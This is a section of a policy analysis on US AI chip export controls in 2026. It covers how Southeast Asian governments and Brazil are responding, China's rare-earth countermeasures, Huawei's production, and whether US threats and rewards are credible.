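Several governments have begun to help BIS look for missing chips, but most also want to keep trading with China. In this section, an outside state is one, such as China, whose companies generally need a US licence to receive advanced chips.

### Cooperation short of enforcement

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the Remote Access Rule, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government could facilitate US checks on how companies in Singapore use advanced chips. He added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use the country to get around them, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

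US inspectors could therefore check whether a data centre still has its servers and who is renting them. But if the operator had broken only a US rule, BIS would have to act alone.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export American AI chips from the country or move them through it. The government also plans to make data centres disclose their chips, but The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that this will cover only chips under US export controls. A data centre bill is expected to reach parliament in 2027.

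Malaysian officials know very little about who has the chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of buyers. His ministry also had no details of data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Operators had never had to disclose their customers, he said, and most had promised them confidentiality. Some operators only provide space and power for other companies' servers and may not know who uses them.

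Malaysia has gone further than the United States asked in one respect. In November, BIS put Megaspeed and six related businesses on the Entity List, which mainly restricts the supply of controlled goods. Malaysia's trade ministry then arranged for data centres to be told not to host the businesses, lease them space or provide them with services, The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports.

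Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to be a hub for sending American chips to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects. Ang reports that earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with no AI chips in them. Indonesia has no dedicated export control law, so evidently a government can give useful help in a single case without such a law.

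### Bargaining for better terms

Singapore wants what it calls "trusted access" for its companies. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met BIS head Jeffrey Kessler on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements but have not announced any terms. One option could be an approved list like the UAE's, and Singapore's record of joint inspections gives it a good case for one.

Malaysia has said more openly which US conditions it will accept. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he would accept a US condition that chips made by American companies in Malaysia go only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had told President Trump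 this in Manila in November.

The condition Anwar described covers chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the November rule covers chips arriving at Malaysian data centres. He seems to be offering a concession on factory exports to protect American investment while keeping Chinese investors. He would be giving up little, since he regards where a company sends its chips as the company's own business. He compared such a company to a Saudi oil investor who wants the oil sent to Saudi Arabia for processing.

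Malaysia has reason to keep both groups. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports that in the first nine months of 2026 Malaysia approved investments of about 60 billion ringgit from the United States and about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. China has also objected to Malaysia moving closer to US policy. In November 2025 its commerce ministry expressed serious concerns about parts of Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States.

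Negotiating a general trade agreement did not spare Thailand from the chip rule. BIS added the country to the licence list in the same week that Trump signed a document in Manila marking the "substantial conclusion" of the agreement, WGCU reports.

Brazil was slower to react. The day after the announcement, the subject had caused little concern in the government, though officials had not ruled out negotiating or contesting the rule, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. They recognised that the United States had great influence over the supply of these chips. The government then set up a task force to measure the effects. ABES, an association of about 2,000 software and technology companies, complained in Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026) that the rule could create unequal competition between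 Brazilian companies and American subsidiaries. Brazil has some bargaining power because it holds the world's second-largest known reserves of rare earths, which the United States wants to buy from somewhere other than China.

### Huawei as an alternative

A government that dislikes the American terms could buy chips from Huawei, but BIS has tried to make this risky too. When it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned companies about Huawei's Ascend AI chips. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably had the chips made with American technology and without permission, so even storing or servicing one would be presumed to break US law. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce this guidance could be breaking Chinese law.

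On 19 May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips in a national AI project. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, and the trade ministry said the project was private. In July, the press reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed any deals.

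These episodes suggest that Huawei has so far been more useful to governments as an argument in negotiations than as a supplier. Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make, so it has few to export. In the ten-state example, replacing half of the lost trade was enough to stop any state from joining the treaty. Huawei is a long way from replacing that much.

Southeast Asian governments have mostly hedged by welcoming both American and Chinese data centres. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute told CNA that they were trying to stay neutral, but that hosting both countries' systems made them look like "friends to their own friends' enemies". The new limit on renting to Chinese companies has made this neutrality harder to maintain.

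### China's retaliation

China's protests have become sharper. In June 2026, after BIS issued its guidance on foreign subsidiaries, the commerce ministry urged the United States to stop its "discriminatory measures", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), which mentions no threat to respond. On 17 November the ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted with the Remote Access Rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". As of early December, China is not known to have taken any countermeasures against the rule.

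The threat is serious because China has carried out similar ones. In April 2025, it responded to US tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and within weeks some car factories in the United States and Europe stopped production because they had run out of magnets.

#### The October 2025 rules

On 9 October 2025, China announced much broader controls that resembled the American ones. They would have applied to trade between other countries in certain foreign-made materials, mainly when Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the materials' value or when foreign companies had used Chinese rare-earth technology to make them. For example, a German company that made magnets with a little Chinese dysprosium would have needed China's permission to sell them to an American carmaker.

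Under the rules, Chinese officials would also have decided case by case whether to approve rare earths for making advanced logic and memory chips, for the machines that make them, and for AI research with possible military uses. They would generally have refused foreign military buyers. ASML and TSMC could therefore have needed Chinese approval for some of their materials, although neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan had agreed to the rules. American rules put many companies in the same position.

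China issued its rule ten days after BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list, including thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each government suspended its rule for a year. China's requirement for foreign-made goods had not yet taken effect.

The two governments later extended their truce to 10 January 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule suspended until that day. China's October rules should also stay suspended until then if China keeps to the same timetable. The suspension never covered the April 2025 licence requirements, and rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026.

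China has also used its supply chain against a US partner. In October 2025 it blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips, after the Dutch government took powers over the company to limit its Chinese owner's influence. European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A government deciding how closely to follow the United States also has to consider what China might do.

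### China's own AI chips

China has also tried to replace American chips at home. According to press reports, officials told state-funded data centres in late 2025 to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects in the early stages of construction.

Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, and the available figures differ widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. In September, press reports citing unnamed sources said it planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That would mean about 300,000 in 2025, well above Kessler's maximum.

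A 910C has about 12,500 TPP, or almost 80% of an H100's. If Huawei met its plan for 2026, it would add about 470,000 H100-equivalents in a year. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers brought into China in 2025, so neither source of supply is small compared with the other. (The plan was for one model only, and other Chinese companies also make AI chips.)

The plan is an uncertain guide to what China can do alone, because Huawei has relied on foreign parts. Some of its earlier chips contained parts that TSMC had made before the gap in TSMC's customer checks came to light, and Huawei stockpiled South Korean high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Once these stocks run out, production depends on Chinese factories. Huawei said in September 2025 that its next generation of chips would use memory of its own design, but that memory is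 difficult to make in large quantities.

### Two tests of credibility

Outside states have to decide whether to believe what the US government says it will do. A threat works only if the government carries it out against those who ignore it. A reward works only if those who don't comply can't get it too. The main US decisions since January 2025 do unevenly on both tests:

| US decision | Did the government carry out the threat? | Who got the benefit? |
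|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | No, BIS never enforced it | Countries kept their access whether or not they had aligned with US policy |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | For six weeks | Chinese companies, after China had threatened to restrict rare earths |
| H200 sales to China, announced December 2025 | The government relaxed an existing restriction | Chinese buyers, without any change in their government's policy |
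| Draft rule, withdrawn March 2026 | No | Countries that had not promised any investment |
| Remote Access Rule, November 2026 | Yes for the licence requirement; nobody has tested the threat against countries | American companies, and countries not on the list |

The Diffusion Rule and the withdrawn draft failed both tests. A Tier 2 government that had spent the spring of 2025 rewriting its export controls would have received nothing in return, while a government that had done nothing would have been no worse off. The lesson from the Affiliates Rule is narrower, since only a state that controls something as important as rare earths can get a rule suspended in this way.

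The H200 decision is the clearest failure of the second test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the decision creates ambiguity and enforcement problems, and gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have. Favoured states still have an advantage, though a smaller one than before, because the United States continues to withhold more powerful chips from China. A German company can buy a B300, which has more than three times the H200's processing performance, but a Chinese company can't lawfully buy one.

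#### Did Malaysia comply?

The United States finally imposed restrictions with the November rule, but for a threat to be credible, states that comply must also be spared. Malaysia introduced its permits in July 2025 and signed a clause on aligning with US export controls that October, yet BIS still put it on the licence list.

BIS could argue that Malaysia had not solved the problem. The permits cover chips leaving the country but do nothing about Chinese companies renting chips inside it. Johari's statement that officials don't know who imports the chips supports that argument. But without a published standard, other governments can't tell whether Malaysia did too little or whether nothing it could have done would have been enough.

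The penalty is also modest for the country as a whole. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that CIMB Bank estimated the rule would lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in a worst-case scenario. That scenario assumes six months of disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of those under construction. Import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion could cost far more, but BIS has promised only to "consider" them.

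#### Trump's statement on data centres abroad

BIS's exemption for American companies in the five listed countries took effect on 19 November. The next day Trump said of American companies building data centres in other countries, "We're not going to allow that to happen." WGCU reports that he announced penalties for companies that tried, but it does not give the legal basis or starting date, or define an American data centre.

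If Trump carried this out, he would take the reward away from the states that had done most to earn it, such as the UAE, which made its investment and security promises partly to attract American data centres. If he did nothing, outside states would have one more reason to doubt what US officials say. He may have meant it mainly to encourage building at home, since he had just been urging American communities to accept data centres.

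Anwar does not seem to have changed his plans because of it. Eleven days later he still described American companies as central to Malaysia's negotiations and cited a $15 billion Google project. He may not have believed Trump, or he may have had no better option. He told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

### Flexibility or consistency

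Defenders of the reversals can argue that reversing course keeps customers and leaves the United States with something to trade. Trump made the first argument on 20 November, saying that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading company eToro, told CNA that the November rule could give Trump a "fresh bargaining chip" for his meeting with Xi. A control is useful in bargaining only if the president can relax it.

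Reversals also matter less if outside states judge US policy by its general direction. Morrison Foerster describes US controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022, with a clear long-term trend. Governments that expect rules to eventually tighten have a reason to prepare, even if a particular rule is reversed. Rhodium Group's *All In*, written about the October 2023 controls, describes US policy as a bet that partners would eventually stop resisting and align, even as China and others tried to replace American technology.

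The case against reversals is that governments learn from them to wait. Suppose a government loses 4 units by aligning its export controls with a US rule, and gains 10 units from better access if the rule lasts. If the rule has probability *p* of lasting, a government that must decide immediately expects a net gain of 10*p* − 4, so it aligns its controls if *p* is above 40%.

Suppose the government can instead wait to see whether the rule survives, then align at an extra cost of 1 unit for the delay. Waiting is worth 5*p*, because the government aligns only if the rule lasts. Acting early is worth 10*p* − 4, which is better only if *p* is above 80%. After what happened to the Diffusion Rule and the draft, few governments would be that confident. If the delay cost 5 units instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 44%, so the United States could make up for some of its unpredictability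 by giving latecomers much worse terms.

Early action is even riskier because the United States has changed what it asks for. It sought policy assurances from governments under the Diffusion Rule, added investment in the draft, and considers enforcement and cooperation with BIS under the November rule. Improving their own export controls would have helped governments under at least the first and last of these, so it is the safest preparation. A government that had invested billions in American data centres to satisfy the draft would gain little from it under the November rule.

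Foreign observers may also doubt that the latest rule will last, because the US government was apparently split over issuing it. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University called the rule hasty and said it reflected "departmental power struggles". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but American lawyers have noticed the same split.

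#### What the evidence can distinguish

Malaysia's permit rule is some evidence for flexibility. The government announced it on 14 July 2025, ten days after press reports that the United States was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand. BIS had not published any, so the prospect of restrictions seems to have been enough to make Malaysia act. But Malaysia did not announce its disclosure rules until November 2026, when the Megaspeed scandal had made a US response likely, and its most specific promises came after the rule itself. Second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said "We will comply" on 25 November.

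The investment figures do not show investors waiting. Malaysia approved 350.4 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026, 21% more than a year earlier, and data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of it. This was after both the Diffusion Rule and the draft had been dropped. But approved investment is not always spent, and some investors may have rushed to invest before a stricter rule. None of these figures covers the period since 16 November.

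Only expert opinion is available for that period. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told The Straits Times that capital had "become more selective" in Johor, Malaysia's main data centre region, but had not fled. Matthias Hendrichs, the adviser to AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Both work with the industry and hear about deals early, but neither has published data.

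Surveys don't settle the question either. Each year, the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute asks roughly 2,000 Southeast Asian officials, academics and business people which side their region should choose if it had to align with either China or the United States. In 2024, 50.5% chose China. In early 2025, 52.3% chose the United States, although the institute was collecting answers when the Diffusion Rule came out and put most of the region in the second tier. The survey question covers everything from trade to the South China Sea, so a small shift is weak evidence of how respondents view chip controls.

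The evidence so far is mostly against the claim that selling chips to China preserves American market share. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20, and they later held up the H200 too. Sales can preserve market share only if China wants to buy, and its government has been trying to make Chinese companies less dependent on American chips. Supporters of the sales could reply that years of restrictions created this attitude, and that changing it might take years of reliable supply.

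The next few months will bring better evidence on whether governments should wait. If the truce ends on 10 January without an extension, the Affiliates Rule will return and China may bring back its rare-earth rules. On 17 February, data centres above the limit for Chinese customers will need a licence to continue. If BIS then penalises data centres that have neither applied nor cut back, governments that planned to wait will have a reason to reconsider. Another postponement would suggest that waiting was the right choice.
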